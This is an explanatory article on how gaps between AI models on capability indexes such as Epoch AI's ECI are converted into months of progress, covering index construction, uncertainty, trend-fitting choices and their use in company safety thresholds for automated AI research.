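# Converting a Capability-Index Gap Between AI Models into Months of Progress

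## What it means to express a capability gap in months

AI companies and independent groups test new AI models on large collections of tasks, and some combine the results into a capability index, a single number for a model's general ability. The number has no natural unit, so forecasters often restate the difference between two models' scores as time. For example, "six months of progress in two" means that the newer model was released two months after the older one but outscores it by as much as the best scores usually rise in six months. The conversion divides the score gap by the usual monthly rise in the best scores, and the difficulty lies in determining those two inputs.

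### Benchmarks, saturation and the index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark might contain 30 competition math problems, while another might contain several hundred bugs in real software for the model to fix. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right.

Such scores compare models well only within a limited range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. A test separates models only while their scores fall between these extremes, and models improve so fast that this period is short. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In figures published in May 2026 by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI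 Standards and Innovation, GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, and V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each solved 96% of the problems in PUMaC 2024, a set of high-school competition mathematics. The two models seem equal on those scores alone, but on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this leaves no continuous series of scores for a long-term trend line. There may be no test on which a 2023 model and a 2026 model both score far enough from 0% and 100% for the results to be informative.

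An index can compare older and newer models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, because models released between them were tested on both the older benchmarks and the newer ones. The best-known public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI infers their relative difficulty statistically from models tested on several of them. A model scores higher if it does better on the harder benchmarks.

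An ECI score means nothing on its own. Epoch AI chose the scale for convenience, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released by Anthropic in June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (released by OpenAI in August 2025) at 150. Those two points determine the rest of the scale, much as two fixed points determine the Celsius scale, on which 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Differences between scores are informative, however. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper climb over time means faster progress.

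But few people have a feel for how big a gap of 8 points is. One way to make it easier to understand is to convert each index score into the percentages that a model with that score would probably get on particular benchmarks, using curves published by Epoch AI. Another is to express the gap in months, which is possible with any index whose past scores are dated.

### The basic conversion

Converting a gap into months requires a record of how fast scores have risen. The frontier is the highest score reached by any model released up to a given date. It rises in steps because it moves only when a new model beats all earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. After February 2024, the lead changed 17 times and the median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

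A forecaster smooths these steps into a reference trend, a line fitted to past scores, whose slope gives the usual gain in points per month. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the models that were the best in the world when they were released. In its data of 1 September 2026, the line rises 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The frontier can be above or below this line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised the frontier to 162.5 in June 2026, half a point above the line, and no model in the data beat it before the end of August. By then the line, extended forward, had reached 165.0.

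With a slope in hand, the formula is short:

months of progress = gap in points ÷ points gained per month on the reference trend

On a hypothetical index, the reference trend rises by 1.5 points a month. Model A is released on 1 January and scores 120, and Model B is released on 1 March and scores 129. The 9-point gap equals six months of progress at the trend rate (9 ÷ 1.5 = 6), although the models were released two months apart.

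The months in the answer are a unit of capability, just as an hour is a unit of distance when people call a town "an hour away." That phrase assumes a speed, and the same road would take a different number of hours at a different speed. So the six months in the example are neither a forecast of how long a rival will need to match Model B nor an estimate of how long its developer worked on it.

### Progress between models, surprise and lag

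People use months to answer three different questions, and they often quote the answer to one as though it settled another.

The number of months of progress between two models is the gap between their scores divided by the slope of the reference trend.

A separate measure, months ahead of trend, shows how early a model arrived. It is the time between the date the model reached its score and the later date when the reference trend would have reached it. Suppose Model A sat exactly on the trend line. The line then reaches 129 on 1 July, so Model B, which reached that score on 1 March, is four months ahead of trend. Model A's score doesn't affect this figure. If A had scored 117 and the line were unchanged, the gap to B would have been 12 points, or eight months of progress, but B would still have been only four months ahead of trend. So a large jump from a weak predecessor may leave a model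 only slightly ahead of trend.

Lag is the time between the frontier first reaching a score and a trailing model, developer or country reaching it. Suppose a rival releases Model C on 1 September with a score of 126. The frontier first passed 126 on 1 March, with Model B, so the rival's lag is six months. Dividing the 3-point gap between B and C by the slope gives two months. Both calculations are correct. The leader passed the rival's score six months earlier, but the gap between their models equals two months of progress at the usual rate.

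The distinction also matters with real scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and calculates a model's lag from the earliest date on which any proprietary model had reached the same score. On that measure, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed by only 3.4 months in June 2026 because it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but it scored 51 when the best proprietary model scored 60.

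### Who makes the conversion, and for what

Gaps in months are often used to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards found an average lag of about four months on the ECI since January 2026. This figure interests people who worry about misuse because it suggests how soon an ability that companies can guard behind a closed service will be available for download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

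Governments use these gaps to compare countries. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the center is also responsible for assessing the state of international AI competition. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, resembled GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in cybersecurity. Going by release dates, GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months overall and four in cybersecurity, so a single national figure hides differences between models and between capabilities.

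Forecasters also want to know whether a release should surprise them, a question that became contentious with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A distance from the trend means little without an idea of how widely models usually scatter around it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, 1.6 points above the line. Epoch AI gives a range of 157.2 to 164.8 for a new frontier model at that date, with 90% probability, so the score was unremarkable. (The test is a gentle one, since Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 Pro itself in fitting the line.)

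Other people use the conversion to revise their timelines, their estimates of when AI will reach some milestone. If a forecaster expects a milestone in two years at the old pace, a model four months ahead of trend might bring the date forward by four months, provided the pace then returns to normal. A lasting doubling of the pace would cut the wait to one year. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published an investigation of research inside Anthropic, which concluded that progress there had roughly doubled. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many people shortened their timelines because of the report.

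The conversion matters most in company safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One of the two ways to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the baseline rate, which means 24 months of progress in 12 months. The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the speedup.

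In the policy's example, a baseline year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 9. A year at double that rate contains two ninefold increases, so it multiplies the effective scale by 81. An earlier wording of the threshold could also be read as requiring only that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April 2026, with good reason, because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress.

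METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which METR calls the AECI, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A threshold of 2 falls inside that interval, so modest changes in the index or the baseline could put the estimate on either side of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic then declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing of 10 November. According to the passage of the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, and expressly not on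 observations of current models.

OpenAI included a similar idea in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. One sign of critical danger would be a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gave no way to measure equivalence between releases. A capability index is an obvious candidate. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the step from o1 to o3 is 4.4 points.

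According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the speed of progress matters because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### The choices that move the answer

A forecaster has to make several choices to convert test results into months, beginning with which index to use. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models two months old, while CAISI found a gap of eight months with its own set. Every index score also has a margin of error, which carries over into the months. The forecaster then has to choose a rate of progress. A gap of 7 points is six months at 14 points a year, but fourteen months at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for models without reasoning. The method of calculation matters as well. According to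 Epoch AI, the four-month lag of open-weight models went with an average gap of 8 points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The forecaster should also consider corrections, such as for developers who tune their models to well-known benchmarks. If a model is ahead of trend, the forecaster has to decide whether the pace has changed or the model is a single jump. It is also uncertain whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, and how much of a gain on benchmarks carries over to real work.

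## How a capability index is built and how certain a gap on it is

The public ECI uses a statistical method from Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper. The method uses benchmark scores alone to estimate one capability number for each AI model and one difficulty number for each benchmark. It resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that this technique makes it possible to compare students who took exams of different difficulty.

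### From capability to score

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark rises roughly in line with its capability between the limits of 0% and 100%. Smoothing the bends at those limits gives an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score, between 0 and 1, that model m should get on benchmark b.
- C_m is the capability of model m. On the ECI, this is the model's index score.
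- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as capability. A model whose capability equals D_b should score 50%.
- α_b is the slope of benchmark b, which determines how quickly scores rise around that midpoint.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The slope reflects how widely the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one needs only slightly more capability to do most of them, so the curve is steep. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML (slope 0.08), but only about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability near that level, but it is useful over a narrower range.

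To get from a score back to a capability, turn the formula around:

C_m = D_b + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α_b

The logarithm in this version is called the log-odds of the score. Scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability because small changes in them correspond to large changes in log-odds. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the step from 50% to 53% corresponds to 1.2 points of capability, while the step from 95% to 98% corresponds to 9.5. A few lucky guesses or faulty answer keys could produce either step.

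The biggest simplification is to give each model only one number. Ho and colleagues tested how well that number predicts actual scores and found an average R² (the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for) of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. Some of the errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several doing worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension, strong coding with weak vision and math, and called it "Claudiness".

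### How overlapping results link models

Suppose a forecaster wants to compare Models A and C, which share no benchmark, and has these four results. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | no result |
| Model B | 80% | 20% |
| Model C | no result | 50% |

Model A's capability equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark, because A scores 50% on it. Model B scores 80% on the same benchmark, which puts B 13.9 points above A (ln 4 ÷ 0.1). B scores 20% on the hard benchmark, which puts B 13.9 points below that benchmark's difficulty. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability equals that difficulty and is 27.7 points above A's. If A has an index score of 100, B has 113.9 and C has 127.7. The formula also predicts the two missing results. A should score about 6% on the hard benchmark, and C should score about 94%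 on the easy one. Averaging the available results would have rated the three models as equal, since each averages 50%.

The comparison between A and C depends on Model B. If B had scored 25% on the hard benchmark instead of 20%, C's lead over A would be 24.8 points. The comparison also depends on the slopes, which the example assumes. With a slope of 0.2 on the hard benchmark, C would be 6.9 points above B instead of 13.9. Four results are too few to determine the slopes as well as the other parameters, so a real index needs many models with results on several benchmarks each.

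Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

The method uses no release dates or information about computing power. This matters for the conversion to months because it makes the steady rise of the frontier a finding about the scores, not an assumption of the method.

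The choice of benchmarks affects the result, even though nobody sets their difficulty by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same. This happens because they fit each benchmark's average score. Item response theory normally uses results on individual questions, but many benchmarks don't publish those.

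### The two anchors, and why old scores move

Benchmark scores determine how models compare with one another, but whoever builds the index must choose its zero point and unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all predicted scores the same, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes would also leave the predicted scores the same.

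In the paper, Ho and colleagues did this with WinoGrande, an older benchmark of commonsense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The ECI fixes the scores of those two models instead:

ECI score = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet) ÷ (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The two anchors are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI scale, so one of the paper's units equals about 23.8 ECI points. OpenAI's o3 scores 2.51 in the paper, which converts to 146.7 ECI points, close to its score of 147.1 in the September 2026 data.

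Small shifts like this are normal. Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so a new result can move the scores of models whose own results have not changed. In the toy example, suppose a fourth model scores 80% on the easy benchmark and 35% on the hard one. The hard benchmark is 27.7 points harder than the easy one based on Model B's results, but 20.1 points harder based on the new model's. If the fitted difference is halfway between these two estimates, C's lead over A drops by nearly four points, although neither model has new results.

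Some of the real shifts are big enough to matter. Epoch AI earlier listed GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, at 138.8, but its score in the September data is 141.1. The increase equals about two months of progress at the recent trend rate, though new results for GPT-5 nano itself may account for part of it.

The anchors' scores are fixed, so a change in the estimated distance between the anchors rescales all the other scores. Suppose new data widen that distance by 5% and change nothing else. A gap of 7.5 points then shrinks to about 7.1, but the slope of the reference trend shrinks in the same proportion, so the number of months stays the same. This holds only if the gap and the slope come from the same version of the index. Dividing a gap from one version by a slope from another can add or remove months for reasons unrelated to the models. Epoch AI also says it might change the anchors,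 which would prevent direct comparison of old and new scores.

### How certain one score is

In the September 2026 data, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI score of 154.98, with a 90% interval from 153.30 to 156.55. Claude Fable 5 has a score of 162.48, with an interval about twice as wide, from 159.33 to 165.76.

These intervals reflect several kinds of error. A benchmark has a limited number of tasks, so a model's score depends partly on luck. On a test of 30 problems, a model that solves 80% of such problems in the long run will often score 7 percentage points too high or too low. Testers also use different prompts and software, and some of the scores in Epoch AI's collection come from outside sources. Each benchmark's difficulty and slope are estimates too, so an error in either affects every model tested on it.

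The last problem is worst at the top of the scale. Strong models have saturated many older benchmarks, and few models do well on the newest ones, which makes the difficulty of the newest ones hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had somewhat overestimated it. That error would tend to raise the scores of the models that depend most on those benchmarks.

The lack of an interval for an anchor can also mislead. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at exactly 150 with no margin of error only because the scale defines GPT-5's score as 150. Any uncertainty about GPT-5's ability relative to other models appears in the other models' intervals. Subtracting 150 from Fable 5's score and from both ends of its interval therefore gives its lead over GPT-5, which is 12.5 points with a 90% interval of 9.3 to 15.8.

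Scores close to the anchors are often the most precise. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval only 2.3 points wide, while StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a weak model from 2023 with a score of 54.3, has one 39 points wide. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is one exception, with a score of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. A forecaster who used only the central score would miss how uncertain any gap involving that model is.

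### How certain a gap is

The gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 is 7.50 points. Its margin of error is narrower than the range found by subtracting opposite ends of the two scores' intervals, which runs from 159.33 − 156.55 = 2.8 points to 165.76 − 153.30 = 12.5 points. Reaching either end of that range requires one score to be near the top of its interval while the other is near the bottom of its own.

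The errors in the two scores are not independent, because both scores depend on many of the same estimates. If they were independent, we could square the half-widths of the two intervals, about 3.2 and 1.6 points, add them and take the square root, which gives a margin of 3.6 points on the gap.

Suppose the toy example also includes a Model D, which scored 60% on the hard benchmark and took no other test. D is 4.1 points above Model C, which scored 50%. If Model B's 20% on the hard benchmark was bad luck and it should have scored 25%, the benchmark is 2.9 points easier than it seemed, and C and D both drop by 2.9 points relative to A. The gap between C and D remains 4.1 points. Calculating that gap's uncertainty from the separate errors in C and D would count this shared error, even though it cancels out.

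For two intervals that are roughly symmetrical, the margin on the gap is:

margin = √(h₁² + h₂² − 2ρh₁h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the half-widths of the two intervals, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which ranges from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means that when one score is too high, the other usually is too. The last two rows of this table use correlations chosen for illustration:

| Method | 90% range for the 7.5-point gap |
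|---|---|
| Subtracting opposite ends | 2.8 to 12.5 |
| Independent errors (ρ = 0) | 3.9 to 11.1 |
| Moderate correlation (ρ = 0.5) | 4.7 to 10.3 |
| Strong correlation (ρ = 0.8) | 5.4 to 9.6 |

Fable 5 is ahead in every row, but the size of its lead is much less certain than the figure of 7.50 suggests.

Correlated errors can also make a gap less certain, as when one score is above 150 and the other is below 130, on opposite sides of the anchors. If the estimated distance between the anchors is too small, the conversion stretches the scale, so the higher score comes out too high and the lower one too low, and both errors widen the gap. Treating the errors as independent could therefore make the gap between Fable 5 and the original GPT-4, which scores 126.2, look more certain than it is.

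A forecaster who has complete sets of simulated scores doesn't have to guess the correlation. Epoch AI's September analysis uses 500 bootstrap samples, each a version of the index calculated from a random resample of the data. The forecaster can subtract Opus 4.6's score from Fable 5's within each sample, which accounts for how the errors in the two scores are related, and then take the middle 90% of the 500 gaps. Suppose the scores for Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 are 160.0 and 153.5 in one sample, 162.5 and 155.0 in another, and 165.0 and 156.5 in a third. Fable 5's score varies by 5 points and Opus 4.6's by 3, but the gap varies by only 2, from 6.5 to 8.5.

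Even a correct interval covers only the errors that the statistical method accounts for. It leaves out any error from describing a model with a single number, or from a developer tuning a model to well-known benchmarks. The single-number error may be smaller for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 than for two models from different companies, because Claude models have tended to share the same strengths and weaknesses.

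### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index's S-shaped formula to the data, but the formula and the two anchors are the same. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

The original method looked for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the data. Ho and colleagues drew error bars by checking how far they could move one value before the overall error of the fit rose by 5%. Those bars show how sensitive the fit is to each value, but the 5% is a convention and doesn't correspond to a particular probability. A Bayesian model instead produces a probability distribution over the possible values, based on the data and the starting assumptions. The published ECI score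 is now the mean of that distribution, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The new method also treats errors in benchmark scores differently. Each benchmark has its own level of noise, which is greatest for models expected to score about 50% and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If the typical error on a benchmark is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is about 4.4 points at 95%. The score near 95% still tells us less about the model's capability, because the curve is so flat there. With a slope of 0.1, a single result leaves capability uncertain by about 4 ECI points at an expected score of 50% and about 9 at 95%.

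For this reason, Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores, once adjusted to a common range, are between 10% and 90%. If a model qualifies, Epoch AI keeps its other scores too.

The computer produces many draws, each a plausible set of values for every model and benchmark, and Epoch AI rescales each draw to the two anchors. To compare two models, one subtracts their scores within each draw, as with the bootstrap samples. The share of draws in which the first model scores higher is the probability that it is more capable, given the method's assumptions. This is more useful than checking whether two intervals overlap. In September, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 were less than a point apart and had widely overlapping intervals, which don't show how likely it is that Fable 5 was really ahead.

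The new method describes the scatter of results with a beta distribution, which doesn't allow for a score of exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore changes anything below 0.1% to 0.1% and anything above 99.9% to 99.9%. The choice of cutoff affects the index, as Tim H objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026). A result's effect on the estimated capability depends on its log-odds, and a perfect score has log-odds of 4.6 if it is changed to 99%, 6.9 if it is changed to 99.9% and 9.2 if it is changed to 99.99%. The strongest models, which interest forecasters most, may be the most affected because they are likely to have the most perfect scores.

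A new fitting method can change scores even if the test results stay the same, because it weights the mismatches between predicted and actual results differently. Gaps and slopes from the September 2026 data should therefore not be mixed with those from a Bayesian fit.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic began publishing results from its own version, the AECI, in the system card (a developer's description of a model and its tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI uses the same method as the ECI but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by the statistical consultant abstatisticalconsulting. Anthropic shared the scores only as a plot, so the consultant had to read the values off it.

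The outside reference page *Epoch AI* describes an index with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal and public parts, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores. Converting an AECI gap into months therefore requires an AECI slope.

In the toy example, Models C and D took the same hard benchmark, so the gap between them was well determined, but their distance from Model A depended entirely on Model B. Similarly, the AECI could measure the gap between two Claude models quite precisely if both took many of the internal benchmarks, while leaving their distance from other companies' models much less certain. Using so many internal benchmarks may help with saturation at the top of the scale, but it also makes the result depend heavily on Anthropic's choice of tests. Outsiders cannot leave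 some of these benchmarks out and rerun the calculation to see how much the gap changes.

### A weighted average: the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index more simply, as a weighted average of each model's benchmark scores, without estimating how difficult the benchmarks are. The company sets the weights according to how much it thinks each test should count.

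Such an index is easy to check with a calculator. Unlike on the ECI, adding a new model does not change earlier models' scores. However, a fair average requires results for every model on the same tests, so it cannot by itself link models that share no tests.

Averages also behave differently near the top. Take the two benchmarks from the toy example, give them equal weight, and let capability rise in equal steps of 13.9 points:

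| Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0 | 50% | 6% | 28% |
| 113.9 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 127.7 | 94% | 50% | 72% |
| 141.6 | 98% | 80% | 89% |
| 155.5 | 99.6% | 94% | 97% |

The first two steps each add 22 points to the average, but the last adds only 8. On such an index, steady progress looks like a slowdown as the benchmarks saturate, until the company replaces them with harder ones. A forecaster who divides a gap measured during saturation by a slope from an earlier period would get too few months.

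Points on the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI are different units, even when the numbers look similar. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind the best proprietary model on the Artificial Analysis index. On the ECI, using the September data, GLM-5.2 was 10.5 points behind Fable 5.

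## Choosing the trend that sets the rate of progress

The slope of the reference trend depends on which models a forecaster fits the line to, and different choices give very different slopes:

| Models in the fit | Number of models | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Best non-reasoning models, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Best non-reasoning models, Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 | 9 | 10.8 |
| All models that led the index, GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 | 18 | 13.6 |
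| Best reasoning models, o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | 13 | 14.2 |
| Anthropic's best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5 | 9 | 15.5 |
| All models that led the index, GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 8 | 16.7 |

The first and fourth rows are the two trends Epoch AI published, to one more decimal place. The other rows are the results of applying the same method, an ordinary least-squares fit, to Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026. The 7.5-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 would equal 14 months of progress at the slope in the first row and a little over five months at the slope in the last.

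### Which models count

Epoch AI fits the line only to models that set a record when they came out. This suits questions about the limit of what AI can do, and it keeps small, cheap models from affecting the result. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 nano, which scores 130.9, and two days later o3, which scores 147.1. A line fitted to all models would pass between such scores, and its slope would depend partly on how many small models companies released in each period.

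Using only records has drawbacks too. Every record counts as one data point, even if the improvement is as small as GPT-5 Pro's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5. Five of the 13 reasoning models in the fit are OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use extra computing power on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the line in April 2026, but the standard GPT-5.5, released the same day, was 1.5 points below it. To judge whether a standard version is ahead of schedule, a forecaster should ideally compare it with earlier standard versions.

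More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Suppose the ability of the best AI systems rises by one point a month, but companies release a new model only once a year. The best available score will then be six points behind the underlying ability on average. If companies switch to a release every two months, the average shortfall drops to one point, so the best available score gains five points on average even though underlying progress hasn't sped up. Something like this happened at the frontier after GPT-4's long lead ended. Fitting a line to models' scores against their release dates avoids the problem, although periods with more releases then contribute more of the data points.

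A forecaster can also use the trend of a single company. The scores of Anthropic's best models have risen by 15.5 points a year since February 2025, faster than the overall frontier, but part of that was catching up. Claude Opus 4 was 4 points behind o3 when it came out in May 2025, while Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026. A company that has taken the lead can no longer gain by catching up. The trend can also be fitted only to recent models. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities*, for example, puts Fable 5.1 exactly on the "Mythos-era trend line" of Anthropic's internal index, but a model on such a line can still be well above a line fitted to older models.

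### The first estimate: a break in April 2024

Epoch AI first measured a change of pace using scores up to December 2025. It added models from before 2023, which the public index leaves out because few benchmark scores exist for them. This gave 149 models, 17 of which had set records.

They then fitted a bent line, two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint, to those 17 scores. They tried 5,000 breakpoint dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The slope ratio (the later rate divided by the earlier one) was 1.85.

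A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. The researchers therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, statistics that penalize extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the bent line scored 43.6 on AIC against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. In 2,000 random resamples of the records, the bent line scored lower about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

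This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% range for the slope ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, and the range for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The same method gave a smaller and later acceleration for METR's time horizons, of 40% in October 2024. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%.

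The first reasoning models could still be the cause of the ECI breakpoint, even though its whole range falls before they came out in September 2024. The two segments had to meet, so if scores jumped suddenly that September, the line could follow them only by starting to bend earlier.

### Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models

In its analysis of the September 2026 data, Epoch AI fitted two lines independently, so they don't have to meet. One covers the non-reasoning models that were the best of their kind at release, and the other covers the reasoning models that were the best of theirs. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14.

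The two lines overlap in time because five of the ten non-reasoning models came out after o1-mini, the first model on the reasoning line. None of those five led the index overall. The non-reasoning line therefore shows how fast non-reasoning models improved, but after September 2024 it no longer shows how fast the frontier improved.

The researchers sorted the models by hand. They classed every model up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They classed every later model as a reasoning model. This misclassifies a few, such as GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. The error doesn't affect the slope, because GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 when the record was 144.6.

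On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The new models therefore brought a jump of almost 5 points as well as a steeper slope. Extended backward, the two lines cross in early February 2024, only two months before the April breakpoint in the earlier analysis. That breakpoint may be a side effect of making the segments meet, so it is weak evidence that the pace changed before reasoning models arrived.

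The slope of 6 is much less reliable than the slope of 14 because it depends heavily on one model. Epoch AI starts the non-reasoning line at GPT-4, which it judges to be the first true frontier model in the standard data. GPT-4 was exceptionally strong for its time, scoring 3.2 points above the line even though the fit includes it. Claude 3 Opus set the next record almost a year later, and it scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4. Starting the line at Claude 3 Opus raises the slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, which lowers the ratio of the reasoning slope to the non-reasoning slope from 2.2 to 1.3.

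Neither starting point is clearly right. A line that begins at GPT-4 includes the slow year after its release but not the leap before it, while a line that begins at Claude 3 Opus leaves out both. The earlier analysis went back to December 2021, so it included both, and its estimate of 8.3 points a year is between the other two. Anyone who says that progress has doubled relative to the period before reasoning models should check whether the claim holds with a different starting point.

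The slope of the reasoning line is steadier. Starting the line at o1 instead of o1-mini changes the slope only from 14.2 to 13.9. Starting at GPT-5 in August 2025 gives 16.7, but that line is based on only eight models released over ten months, so one or two strong releases near the end could account for much of the difference.

A single line through all 18 models that led the index has a slope of 13.6, close to the reasoning line's, but this is largely a coincidence. Most of the 18 models are recent, and the line represents the September 2024 jump as steady growth. It passes more than 9 points below GPT-4's score. The slope is usable for the period since late 2024, but using the line to judge whether an older model was ahead of its time would give badly wrong results.

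### Straight lines and curves

If progress is speeding up continuously, no straight line is right for long. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared straight lines with several kinds of curve on four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts as an equal step;
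- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, among them FrontierMath and mock versions of the AIME competition;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line. Others included separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and accelerating curves. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

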